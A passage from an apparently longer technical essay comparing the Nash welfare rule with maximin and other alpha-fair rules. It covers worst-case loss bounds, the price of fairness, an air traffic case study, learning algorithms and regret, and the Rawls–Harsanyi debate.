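A problem with a single linear constraint reaches this limit exactly. The agents share a budget, as in the tutor example, and a unit of value for agent 1 uses y^α times as much of the budget as a unit for anyone else. The alpha-fair policy gives each of the others y times as much value as agent 1, and maximin gives everyone the same.

What happens as y increases depends on α:

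- Below α = 1, the numerator grows without limit while the denominator approaches 1, so the loss ratio has no upper bound. Two agents are enough. With two pupils and α = 0.5, if one pupil needs c hours for a mark and the other needs one hour, the loss ratio is exactly c.
- At α = 1, the numerator is always n, and the ratio approaches n without reaching it.
- Above α = 1, the ratio rises to a peak and then falls back towards 1.

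At α = 2, the largest possible loss ratio is (1 + √n)/2, reached at y = 1 + √n. The tutor example is the worst case for four agents, with y = 3 and a loss ratio of 1.5.

For any α above 1, the largest loss ratio L satisfies

(L − 1) × L^(α−1) = (n − 1) × (α − 1)^(α−1) ÷ α^α

and every agent except the worst-off one gets α/(α − 1) times the maximin value. Letting these agents' values differ doesn't raise the limit, because the same y is the worst for each of them. When n is large, L grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With a million agents, the limit is a million under the Nash rule, about 500 at α = 2 and about 53 at α = 3.

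The Nash rule is therefore the least inequality-averse rule in the family that puts any general limit on the worst-off agent's loss. A rule with α = 0.99 has no such limit, although it usually makes almost the same choice as the Nash rule and would differ noticeably only in problems with enormous differences in value.

Raising α above 1 protects the worst-off agent but removes a guarantee for the others. Under the Nash rule, every agent keeps at least 1/n of its personal best. In the tutor example, the personal bests are 2 marks for pupil 1 and 18 for each of the others, and the Nash rule gives each pupil a quarter of that. At α = 2, pupil 1 gets half of its personal best and the others get only a sixth of theirs. If pupil 1 needed more hours per mark, the others' fraction could fall arbitrarily close to zero. The Nash rule is the only one in the family that guarantees every agent a fixed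 fraction of its personal best whatever the agents' scales.

### Other values of alpha on an equal scale

If every agent's personal best is 1, even rules with α below 1 have a limit. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the worst-off agent keeps at least the minimum of

((n − 1)x + x^(1−α)) ÷ (n − 1 + x^(1−α))

as a share of the maximin value, where x ranges from ρ to 1 and ρ is the solution of (1 − ρ)/ρ^α = n − 1.

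The formula comes from the same kind of problem as before, in which the worst-off agent gets x and every other agent gets its personal best of 1. The lower limit ρ is needed because the worst-off agent must also be able to get 1 if the policy favours it alone. At α = 1, ρ is 1/n and the formula gives the equal-scale limit for the Nash rule, n²/(2n − 1). Bertsimas and colleagues show that problems with a single shared resource reach the limit for every α.

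The largest possible loss ratios are:

| α | 4 agents, any scale | 4 agents, equal scale | 10 agents, any scale | 10 agents, equal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | 5.72 | no limit | 41.7 |
| 1 (Nash) | 4 | 2.29 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 3 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

A common scale roughly halves the limit on the loss under the Nash rule but hardly changes it when α is 2 or more. At those values, the worst case no longer requires one agent's personal best to be much smaller than everyone else's. At α = 0.5, the common scale does provide a limit, but that limit grows roughly as the square of the number of agents.

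### The loss in the total

Protecting the worst-off agent usually lowers the sum of the agents' values. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), measured this loss against the largest possible sum. When policies can be mixed and all personal bests are equal, they proved that the percentage loss is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash rule

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin

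For four agents, these limits are 25% and 36%. The worst-off agent's own loss under the Nash rule, compared with maximin, can reach 56.25%.

The Nash limit follows from the sum-of-ratios inequality. Let the W's be the agents' values under the sum rule and S their total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

S² ≤ (W₁/V₁ + … + Wₙ/Vₙ) × (W₁V₁ + … + WₙVₙ)

The first factor is at most n, so W₁V₁ + … + WₙVₙ is at least S²/n. The rest of the Nash total is the sum of (1 − Wᵢ)Vᵢ, which is at least (n − S)/n because every Vᵢ is at least 1/n. Adding the two parts and dividing by S shows that the Nash policy keeps at least

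S/n + 1/S − 1/n

of the largest possible total. This expression is smallest when S = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

The maximin limit has a similar proof. For any maximin value m, there are non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which no policy's weighted average value exceeds m. No weight can exceed m, because each agent can get 1 under some policy. Under the sum rule, the agents fall short of their personal bests by n − S in total, and the weighted shortfall is at least 1 − m. Since no weight exceeds m, the total shortfall must be at least (1 − m)/m, so S is at most n + 1 − 1/m. The maximin total is at least nm, and its share of S is lowest when m = 2/(n + 1).

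Bertsimas and colleagues show that the limit for maximin is exact for any number of agents, while the limit for the Nash rule is exact when √n is a whole number. Their examples are communication networks. A network with four agents, for instance, could have two links of capacity 1, two long connections that use both links, and two short connections that use one link each.

| Rule | Each long connection | Each short connection | Total |
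|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nash | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Maximin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

The Nash rule loses 25% of the total here, the most it can lose with four agents, and maximin loses 33%. Compared with the Nash rule, maximin raises each long connection's rate by a third and lowers each short one's by a third.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, by Cao, Ding and Granot, gives the exact Nash limit for the numbers of agents where the 2011 formula is not exact. The limit is 6.7% for two agents, where the formula gives 8.6%, and 33.3% for six, where it gives 35.0%. The limit for four agents doesn't change, because √4 is a whole number. In the worst case for two agents, the budget is 1, a unit of value takes about 0.73 of the budget for agent 1 and all of it for agent 2, and neither agent can get more than one unit. The sum rule gives them 1 and 0.27, and the Nash rule gives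 them 0.68 and 0.5.

The exact limits on an equal scale are:

| Agents | Loss in total, Nash | Loss in total, maximin | Worst-off agent's loss, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 46.7% | 66.9% | 81% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% | 98.01% |

These worst cases come from different problems, so a row does not show the trade-off in any one decision. In the four-agent problem from the equal-scale section where the worst-off agent loses 56.25%, the Nash rule gives the agents (1, 1, 1, 1/4) and maximin gives everyone 4/7. The sum rule would choose the same policy as the Nash rule, so the Nash rule loses none of the maximum total, while maximin loses about 30% of it. The Nash rule is hardest on the worst-off agent in this problem because helping that agent takes so much from the others.

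When the number of agents, n, is large, the Nash rule keeps at least about 2/√n of the largest possible total utility, and maximin keeps at least about 4/n. Bertsimas and colleagues found that the guaranteed share for rules in the α-fair family shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)).

### Totals when scales differ

Even if personal bests differ, the Nash policy achieves at least 1/n of the largest possible total, because every agent gets at least 1/n of its personal best and no total can exceed the sum of the personal bests. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit when one agent's personal best is far larger than all the others'. The same limit applies to maximin if each agent's utility is measured as a fraction of its personal best.

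Maximin in the original units has no such limit, and neither does any alpha-fair rule with α above 1. Suppose one pupil needs 100 hours to gain a mark and another needs one hour. The sum rule produces 50.5 times as many total marks as maximin, 10 times as many as the rule with α = 2, and 1.98 times as many as the Nash rule. If the slower pupil needed 10,000 hours, the ratio for α = 2 would rise to 100, while the ratio for the Nash rule would stay below 2.

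So when scales can differ without restriction, the Nash rule (α = 1) is the only alpha-fair rule that limits both losses. The worst-off agent's loss is unbounded when α < 1, and the loss in the total is unbounded when α > 1.

A rule outside the family can do better on both measures. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that averaging the sum, Nash and maximin solutions gives a result within a factor of 3 of the best by each criterion. If only the total and the smallest value matter, tossing a coin between the sum policy and the maximin policy keeps at least half the best possible value of each, however many agents there are. In the first tutor example, this gives pupil 1 an expected 0.75 marks and the others 3.75 each, if the sum policy treats those three equally. Compared with the Nash rule, the total falls from 14 to 12, but pupil 1 gets 50% more.

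However, another policy may be better for every agent than such an average, as Bertsimas and colleagues note. The coin toss also depends on the agents' units and doesn't guarantee each agent 1/n of its personal best.

### Random problems

These limits all describe the worst case. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, studied problems in which each agent's value for each indivisible good is drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that if very high values are sufficiently rare, maximin's percentage loss in the total tends to zero as the numbers of agents and goods grow in proportion. The same holds under milder conditions when the number of goods grows and the number of agents stays fixed.

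In the proof for N agents who get one good each, the maximin value is the highest threshold at which every agent can get a different good worth at least that much to them. Such an assignment becomes possible once an agent values a given good above the threshold with probability about (ln N)/N. The maximin value is therefore close to the level that a single draw exceeds with that probability.

If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, the maximin value is ln N − ln ln N. The sum rule gives each good to whoever values it most, for an average of about ln N + 0.58 per agent. The ratio between the two tends to 1 slowly as N grows. With a million agents, the maximin value is about 11.2 and the average under the sum rule is about 14.4.

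When agents' tastes are drawn independently from one distribution, it is very unlikely that every way of helping a particular agent would greatly reduce total welfare. The result therefore applies to large markets where tastes vary at random, but not to problems where the same agent is at a disadvantage throughout. It concerns total welfare under maximin and doesn't directly limit the worst-off agent's loss under the Nash rule.

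### The air traffic study

The air traffic study by Bertsimas and colleagues lets us compare actual losses with these limits. Its four airlines used 54 airports, and the model set when each flight would enter each sector of airspace, subject to sector and airport capacity. A minute of delay in the air counted as much as 1.5 minutes of delay on the ground.

The results for 13 May 2005, in flight minutes, were as follows, with the four-agent limits in brackets:

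| Rule | Total saving | Loss in total | Smallest saving | Worst-off airline's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4,230 | 0% (0%) | 0 | 100% (100%) |
| α = 0.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% (18.3%) | 802.5 | 17.1% (82.5%) |
| Nash | 3,952.5 | 6.6% (25%) | 892.5 | 7.8% (56.25%) |
| α = 2 | 3,907.5 | 7.6% (29.9%) | 930 | 3.9% (32.0%) |
| Maximin | 3,870 | 8.5% (36%) | 967.5 | 0% (0%) |

Under the Nash rule, the worst-off airline's loss was about a seventh of the limit. On the other day, 27 July 2006, it lost 6.7%, and the total fell by 5.2%. The limits assume that schedules can be mixed. A single day's schedule is indivisible, so strictly the limits apply only to lotteries over schedules, although each flight is a small part of an airline's total.

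Almost all of the worst-off airline's gain comes from moving from the sum rule to the Nash rule. The sum rule gave one airline no reduction in delay on the first day and two airlines none on the second. On the first day, moving from the sum rule to the Nash rule reduced total savings by 277.5 minutes and raised the smallest saving from 0 to 892.5 minutes. Moving from the Nash rule to maximin reduced total savings by another 82.5 minutes and raised the smallest saving by another 75 minutes.

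The losses were larger when measured in passenger minutes, where two airlines had personal bests about 1.6 times as large as those of the other two. On 13 May, the loss was 22.7% of the total under the Nash rule and 30.9% under maximin. With these personal bests, the formula in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* limits the Nash rule's loss to about 34%, so the loss that day was about two thirds of the limit.

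Bertsimas and colleagues suggest using the worst-case limits to choose α in advance, partly because airlines would argue over which past days to use as data. With four agents on the same scale, the limits on the loss in the total and on the worst-off agent's loss are about equal at α = 2. A manager who will accept at most a 20% loss for the worst-off agent needs an α of about 3. The actual losses in this study would have supported a lower value. At α = 1, they were already close, at 6.6% for the total and 7.8% for the worst-off airline.

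### Agents with different weights

A decision-maker may want some agents to count for more, for instance because they represent more people. Changing the units wouldn't affect the Nash policy, so weights have to enter as exponents. The rule then maximises

V₁^w₁ × V₂^w₂ × … × Vₙ^wₙ

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive and add up to 1. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of logarithms, and the same small-step argument as before gives

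**w₁W₁/V₁ + … + wₙWₙ/Vₙ ≤ 1**

No term can exceed 1, so an agent with weight w gets at least w times the value it would get under any other policy, including the maximin policy and the one it likes best. The worst-off agent's loss ratio is less than 1 divided by its weight. With equal weights of 1/n, this is the original guarantee.

This limit is also the smallest possible. In the near-worst case from the third section, action a gives agent 1 a value of 0 and every other agent a value of 1, while action b gives every agent a small value d. If agent 1 has weight w, the rule plays b with probability w/(1 − d), if this is at most 1, and the loss ratio is (1 − d)/w. With ten agents and d = 0.01, raising agent 1's weight from a tenth to a half lowers its loss ratio from 9.9 to 1.98 and reduces the value each of the other nine agents gets from 0.9 to 0.5.

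Since the weights add up to 1, so do the guaranteed fractions, and raising one agent's guarantee must lower at least one other agent's. If the four airlines were weighted in proportion to their passengers per flight, the two with more passengers per flight would each be guaranteed about 31% of their personal bests and the other two about 19%, instead of 25% for all four.

### Groups with identical values

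Agents with the same interests protect one another even without special weights. If k agents have values that are identical, or just proportional to one another, they all gain or lose by the same factor. As the third section showed, k agents can't all lose by a factor of more than n/k, so each keeps at least k/n of the value it would have under the maximin policy. This is the same guarantee that a single agent with weight k/n has.

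This matters for policies that affect many people. For a million people, a limit of a million on the loss ratio would be almost useless, but if each person belongs to a group of at least 50,000 with identical interests, the ratio is less than 20. At α = 2, n/k also replaces n in the formula, so the limit for such groups is (1 + √20)/2, or about 2.7.

Agents in a group keep some protection even if their interests are only similar. Suppose that one agent loses by a factor of L under the Nash rule compared with maximin, and that each of the k − 1 others in its group loses by a factor of at least L/2. The group's ratios add up to at least L(k + 1)/2, so L is at most 2n/(k + 1). For a group of 50,000 among a million agents, the limit is just under 40.

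The same property makes the Nash rule sensitive to how a decision-maker counts agents. In the ten-agent example with d = 0.01, agent 1 could enter as nine separate agents with the same values. There would then be 18 agents, nine on each side, and the rule would play b about half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Each copy's loss ratio would be 1.98 instead of 9.9. A decision-maker can prevent this by giving each real party a fixed weight and dividing it among the party's entries.

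## Does the guarantee survive if the policy is learned or only nearly optimal?

The proof that the worst-off agent loses less than a factor of n assumes that the policy has the largest possible product of values. If the product is 1% below its maximum, the limit on this factor for ten agents rises from 10 to about 11.5, so the guarantee survives small errors. But many algorithms that approximate or learn the Nash policy have much weaker guarantees, some of which allow an agent to get almost nothing.

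### Computing the exact policies

When the decision-maker knows the environment, Mandal and Gan compute both policies by solving for the visit frequencies q described in the second section. The conditions on q are linear, and so is each agent's value, Vᵢ(q).

For maximin, one more unknown, z, stands for the smallest value. The problem is to

maximise z, subject to Vᵢ(q) ≥ z for every agent i

Everything here is linear, so this is a linear program. For the Nash policy, the problem is to

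maximise log V₁(q) + … + log Vₙ(q)

This function is concave, so a method that keeps improving it can't get stuck at a local peak below the maximum. With 20 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, there are 10,000 frequencies, however many agents the policy affects. But if each agent chooses its own action, the number of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with 5 actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

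Numerical methods for the concave program stop close to the maximum. Solving an ordinary planning problem with one objective shows whether the result is good enough. If the policy found gives the agents values V₁, …, Vₙ, the problem is to find the policy that maximises the total of the reward r₁(s, a)/V₁ + … + rₙ(s, a)/Vₙ. The maximum total is the largest sum of ratios W₁/V₁ + … + Wₙ/Vₙ that any alternative can reach, where Wᵢ is agent i's value under the alternative. This maximum is exactly n when the policy found is the Nash policy. If it is 10.2 for ten agents, no alternative gives any agent more than 10.2 times what it already has.

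### What a small shortfall does

Let the V's be the agents' values under the policy used, and let g be the gap in log-welfare, which is the largest possible sum of the logarithms of the agents' values minus the sum under that policy. The largest possible product of values is then e^g times the product of the V's. Let the W's be the agents' values under the maximin policy, and let R be the ratio W/V for one particular agent.

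If the decision-maker switches to the maximin policy with probability t, agent i gets

(1 − t)Vᵢ + tWᵢ = Vᵢ × (1 − t + tWᵢ/Vᵢ)

The product of these values can't exceed the best product, so the n factors in brackets multiply to at most e^g. One of them is 1 − t + tR. Each of the others is at least 1 − t, because no value is negative. Therefore

(1 − t + tR) × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ e^g

and, for every t between 0 and 1,

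**R ≤ [e^g × (1 − t)^(−(n−1)) − (1 − t)] ÷ t**

When t is small, (1 − t)^(−(n−1)) is roughly 1 + (n − 1)t. With g = 0, the expression in square brackets is about nt, so the limit tends to n as t shrinks. A positive g adds roughly g/t to the limit, which is large if t is too small. If t = √g, both this term and the approximation error shrink as g tends to zero, so the limit tends to n.

The best choice of t gives the smallest limit, which is the larger solution of

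(R/n)ⁿ × ((n − 1)/(R − 1))ⁿ⁻¹ = e^g

For ten agents, the limits are:

| Product, as a share of the best | Geometric mean, as a share of the best | Limit on R |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 10.4 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 99.0% | 16.1 |
| 50% | 93.3% | 41.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 50% | about 26,400 |

The near-worst case from the third section shows that these limits can't be lowered. In that case, action a gives agent 1 nothing and the other nine agents 1 each, while action b gives everyone d. With d = 0.01, playing b 8.8% of the time instead of the Nash policy's 10.1% lowers the product by 1% and raises agent 1's loss ratio from 9.9 to 11.4. As d tends to zero, the ratio at a 1% shortfall approaches the limit in the table.

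The limit rises quickly at first because the product is almost flat near its maximum, so a small gap in the product allows a much larger change in the policy. For a small gap g, the limit exceeds n by about √(2n(n − 1)g), so halving this excess requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size. Keeping the limit below 10.1 for ten agents requires a product within about 0.005% of the best, which is easy for a numerical solver to reach but hard for a learning algorithm.

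The derivation works for any alternative policy, so the limits also apply when an agent's utility is compared with its personal best. With n = 10, if a policy's product is 1% below the maximum, each agent still keeps at least 1/11.5 of its personal best.

### Guarantees for the geometric mean

Researchers often state approximation guarantees for the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n agents' utilities. Huang and colleagues point out that a multiplicative factor in the geometric mean corresponds to an additive gap in the sum of logarithms. For a factor of c, the gap is n log c, so the same guarantee protects an individual less as the number of agents grows.

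With ten agents, a policy within a factor of 2 of the best geometric mean can have a product 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times smaller than the best. If nine agents get the same as under the Nash policy, the tenth may get only 1/1,024 of what that policy would give it. If the nine gain a little, the tenth may lose even more. In the example with d = 0.01, a policy that plays b about once in 26,000 decisions has half the best geometric mean. The nine get almost 1 each, instead of 0.9 under the Nash policy, and agent 1 gets about 1/26,000 of its maximin value.

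Approximation guarantees are common for indivisible goods, where computing the Nash allocation is NP-hard. *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (Feng and Li, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that comes within a factor of about 1.445 of the optimum, even when agents have different weights. They cite a proof that approximation within a factor smaller than about 1.069 is also NP-hard. Because the factor applies to the geometric mean of utilities, a factor of 1.445 allows the product to be about 40 times too small with ten equally weighted agents, and about 10¹⁶ times too small with a hundred.

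Feng and Li's proof gives each agent a stronger guarantee than this. Their algorithm first solves a relaxed problem in which each agent holds a lottery over bundles of goods, then randomly converts the result into an actual allocation. They prove that, for each agent, the conversion lowers the expected logarithm of the agent's value by at most 1/e, equivalent to a loss of about 31%. The conversion therefore can't, on average, place the whole loss on one agent, which the overall approximation factor alone would allow.

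Barman, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage*, study problems such as an electricity operator that can't meet everyone's demand and must choose which consumers to supply in each period. A consumer's value is the number of periods with supply, plus 1. Their algorithm guarantees a geometric mean of these values within a factor of about 18 of the best possible. With ten consumers, the product of the values could therefore still be more than a trillion times smaller than the best possible. The proof also shows that, for n consumers and any whole number k of at least 4, at most n/k consumers get less than about 1/k of their value under the optimal solution. With 100 consumers and k = 10, at most ten get less than about a tenth of that value. This result doesn't limit how much any one of those ten loses.

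Shortfalls are harder to avoid when goods arrive one at a time and the decision-maker must allocate each before seeing the next. Huang and colleagues study this problem for divisible goods. For arbitrary values, no algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than proportional to n for the geometric mean. If the agents' personal bests differ by a factor of at most λ, Huang and colleagues achieve a factor that grows only slightly faster than log(λn). The product is the geometric mean raised to the power n, so even a logarithmic factor allows a very large shortfall in the product.

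### Learning in an unknown environment

Mandal and Gan also study a decision-maker who knows the rewards but not how actions change the state. The decision-maker acts for T episodes of H steps each and chooses a policy at the start of each episode. Regret is the best possible score minus the score of the policy used, added up over all episodes.

Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. In each episode it picks the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted score. If the prediction was too high, the new data help rule that model out.

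With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove these limits:

| Score | Regret of their algorithm is at most | Some problem forces regret of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Product of values | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |
| Smallest value | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

Regret for the product grows exponentially with the number of agents, n, and the lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this. Regret for the minimum doesn't grow with n. With ten agents and a horizon H of ten steps, Hⁿ⁺¹ is 10¹¹ for the product, while H² is 100 for the minimum.

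Most of this difference comes from the scales of the two scores. Each agent's value can be as large as H, so the product can be as large as Hⁿ. The other n − 1 values multiply any small change in one agent's value, so the product can change by up to Hⁿ⁻¹ times as much. If we divide each score by its largest possible value, the upper limits become nHS√(AT) for the product and HS√(AT) for the minimum, which differ only by a factor of n.

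The problem used to prove the lower bound on regret is another example. All agents have the same rewards, so the Nash policy is also the maximin policy. The decision-maker has to find the one action that slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state, from 1/2 to 1/2 + Δ. Missing it lowers every agent's value by the same small fraction, but the regret is very large because the product of those values is of order (H/2)ⁿ.

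### Why small regret may not protect the worst-off agent

A learner can also have low regret while the worst-off agent gets nothing. In the ten-agent example with d = 0.01, the best product is about 0.00039. A learner that always plays *a* gives agent 1 nothing, so its product is zero and its regret is about 0.00039 per round. A guarantee that average regret after T rounds is at most 1/√T would not rule out this behaviour until T reached about 6.5 million.

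The useful quantity is ε, the average regret divided by the best product. If the product in a round is a share x of the best, the geometric mean is x^(1/n) of the best, which is at least x. These shares average 1 − ε. Because the geometric mean is concave, the agents' average values over all rounds have a geometric mean of at least 1 − ε of the best, and so a product of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of the best. With ten agents and ε = 0.1%, the product is at most about 1% below the best, and the limit of 11.5 applies to the agents' average values. In the example, an ε this small would require average regret below 0.0000004.

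Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, measure regret in the geometric mean instead, partly because it scales in the same way as the values themselves. They study repeated choices with no changing state. Earlier algorithms for such problems achieved average regret of about 1/√T in the product after T rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best achievable rate for the geometric mean with n agents is about 1/T^(1/n). With ten agents, halving the average regret in the geometric mean takes 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in the product.

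Their proof uses a problem in which one agent's value is almost zero. Suppose there are ten agents, 100 actions and a million rounds. Agent 1 gets an average of 0.0001 from one hidden action and nothing from the rest, while the other nine agents always get 1. The Nash and maximin policies both always play the hidden action. A million rounds are too few to identify it reliably, so the learner can do little better than play all actions equally often, which gives agent 1 a hundredth of its maximin value. With ten agents, the exact Nash policy guarantees the worst-off agent at least a tenth. The learner's average regret is below 0.0001 in the product but about 0.15 in the geometric mean.

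Learning is harder still if rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner sees only the results of the action it took. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee that average regret tends to zero for either the product or the geometric mean. If the learner also sees what the other actions would have given, average regret can fall at a rate of about 1/√T, even for the geometric mean.

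A more direct way to preserve the guarantee is to estimate each agent's value to within a small percentage. If every estimate is within 5% of the true value, for every policy and every agent, the sum-of-ratios inequality still holds exactly for the estimated values, so no agent's estimated ratio exceeds n. The true ratio can be larger by a factor of at most 1.05/0.95, so the limit for ten agents is about 11.05. Small values are hard to measure this precisely. If b's value of 0.01 to agent 1 is a 1% chance of a reward of 1, it takes about 40,000 trials of b to bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean.

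Learning the maximin policy protects the worst-off agent more directly. In a second algorithm by Mandal and Gan, one part learns a policy for a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, while another shifts weight towards agents that are behind. They prove that, unless there are very many agents, the worst-off agent's total over T episodes falls short of T times the maximin value by at most about HS√(AT). This shortfall is in the same units as the agent's own value, so if the maximin value is 0.01 and the average shortfall per episode is 0.005, the agent still gets half the maximin value on average.

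*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) instead maximises the total reward subject to a minimum for each agent. It tracks shortfalls from that minimum separately from losses in the total, so shortfalls remain visible even when the total is high.

The term "Nash regret" often refers to a different problem. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a new agent arrives in each round, and the geometric mean is taken over rounds. Those results protect agents who arrive at unlucky times, but they don't compare agents who share one policy. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) proves guarantees for individual runs of a learning algorithm and leaves open how such regret grows when there are several agents.

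### Nash welfare in recent training methods

Deep reinforcement learning departs from the exact Nash policy in further ways. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train several agents together to maximise an alpha-fair score, which is the Nash score at α = 1. At that setting, each update divides each agent's expected gain by that agent's current value, so the update is based on the total of the agents' percentage gains. Xu and colleagues add a positive constant, ν, to every value to keep the logarithms finite.

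Adding even a small constant ν to every agent's value can remove the worst-off agent's protection. The factor-of-n guarantee then applies to ν + Vᵢ instead of Vᵢ, so it gives no protection to an agent whose maximin value is at most (n − 1)ν. In the ten-agent example with d = 0.01, adding 0.0012 to every value is enough to make the Nash rule always play a.

Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised algorithm never lowers the shared score and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise that score by changing only its own policy. The score at such an equilibrium can be far below the maximum. Suppose two agents each choose left or right. They get 1 each if both choose left, 10 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, but it gives each agent only a tenth of its maximin value, while the exact Nash policy guarantees at least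 half.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses Nash welfare to choose among training settings after the agents have learned. One test is Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. For one method with five agents, the setting with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,710 apples on average but left one agent with nothing. The setting chosen by total return produced 1,405. The Nash score includes an offset of 5, so a zero for one agent doesn't make the product zero. In another game, with seven agents, a setting that reached 72% of the optimum had higher Nash welfare than a more productive one that left the poorest agent with a loss.

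Averages over many agents can also hide a loss to one. Caiata and colleagues computed Nash and maximin policies for 7,776 random problems with known rewards and two to ten agents. On average, the Nash policies achieved almost 100% of the largest possible total, and the maximin policies 96%. On a measure of equality based on squared differences between agents, where 1 is best, the Nash policies scored 0.98 and the maximin policies 0.99. These scores suggest that the two rules usually give similar results, but they are weak evidence about the worst-off agent. If perfect equality is possible but nine agents get 0.5 each and the tenth gets 0.2, the equality score is still about 0.98.

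Language models trained on human preferences usually learn from people's choices between two responses. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, these choices depend only on the difference between the responses' values, so adding a constant to all of a person's values doesn't affect the choices. The Nash policy does depend on that constant, so finding it also requires deciding what counts as zero value for each person.

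In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average value and the average value that the trained model provides. Their method limits this ratio for every group in a list chosen in advance, and it conditions the model's responses on the user's group. In tests with human coffee ratings and ratings generated by language models, it lowered distortion in every group they evaluated. One of the methods it outperformed, Nash learning from human feedback, is named after Nash equilibrium and does not maximise the product of people's values.

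## Does the bound favour the Nash rule or count against it?

For a million agents with no shared interests, the Nash rule guarantees the worst-off agent almost nothing. Someone who agrees with Rawls that the worst-off come first has no obvious reason to accept any loss, let alone one this large.

### An equal share of control

The Nash rule guarantees each of n agents 1/n of its personal best. If the agents drew lots to choose the policy, each agent's chance of winning would be worth the same amount. On this view, when there are a million agents, one that gets only a millionth of its personal best has received what an equal share of control is worth.

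No rule can guarantee every agent a fraction larger than 1/n. If each agent likes only its own option and values it at 1, the agents' values add up to 1 under any policy, so at least one agent gets 1/n or less. Maximin also gives everyone 1/n in that case, because the fraction is small when many agents have competing claims.

The guarantee covers only an agent's own chance of winning a draw to choose the action, though an agent can also benefit when someone else wins. In the two-action example, where A gives (1, 10) and B gives (4, 4), agent 1 would choose B and agent 2 would choose A. Drawing lots gives them 2.5 and 7 in expectation, while the Nash policy gives them 3 and 6, so agent 2 would rather draw lots. The draw can't be better than the Nash policy for every agent, because the ratios of the agents' values under the draw to their values under the Nash policy average at most 1.

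The argument from control also extends to groups. Suppose k agents could choose the policy with probability k/n and got nothing the rest of the time. If they were all better off than under the Nash policy, their chosen policy would give each of them more than n/k times its Nash value. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. In budget division, Tang and colleagues call the requirement that no group can gain in this way Core Fair Share. They compare voting rules on six fairness requirements. The Nash rule meets all six, while maximin meets only the weakest, Individual Fair Share.

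None of this fully answers the Rawlsian objection. In the near-worst case with ten agents, action a gives agent 1 nothing and the others 1 each, while action b gives everyone 0.01. The Nash policy gives agent 1 about 0.001, roughly what it would get from a tenth of the control, while maximin would give it 0.01. Equal control explains why agent 1 can't insist on b against nine others, but it doesn't show that control should matter more than need. The other nine agents would have nine tenths of the control however great agent 1's need was.

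### What maximin can cost the other agents

In the same example, switching from the Nash policy to maximin lowers each of the other nine agents' values from 0.9 to 0.01. For every unit that agent 1 gains, the other nine lose 891 units in total. This ratio has no upper limit. If b gave everyone 0.0001, maximin would still always choose it, and the other nine would each get 1/9,000 of what they get from the Nash policy.

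The Nash rule does limit what the others give up for one agent. If we leave agent 1 out of the sum-of-ratios inequality, the other n − 1 ratios sum to at most n, so their average is at most n/(n − 1). With ten agents, even a policy that ignores agent 1 can raise the other nine agents' values by at most a ninth on average. Always playing *a* reaches this limit, because it raises each of their values from 0.9 to 1.

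Even so, the Nash rule can be wasteful. If b gave everyone only a millionth, the Nash policy would still play it about a tenth of the time. Each of the other nine agents would lose about 0.1 so that agent 1 could gain a ten-millionth. The Nash rule's choice does not depend on the size of agent 1's stake, which counts against the rule for anyone who thinks larger benefits matter more.

A defender of maximin can point out that it gives everyone 0.01, about ten times what agent 1 gets under the Nash policy. Perhaps 0.01 is enough to live on and 0.001 is not. This defence works if the numbers measure resources such as food. But if they measure how much each outcome matters to the agents, the difference between surviving and not surviving should take up most of the scale, so the step from 0.001 to 0.01 could not be so much smaller than the step from 0.01 to 0.9.

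### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's answer

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own positions or talents. He argued that they would adopt the difference principle, which judges institutions by the prospects of the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but rejected maximin as the rule for choosing principles.

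*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) begins with someone in New York who can take a dull job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The worst outcome of flying is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

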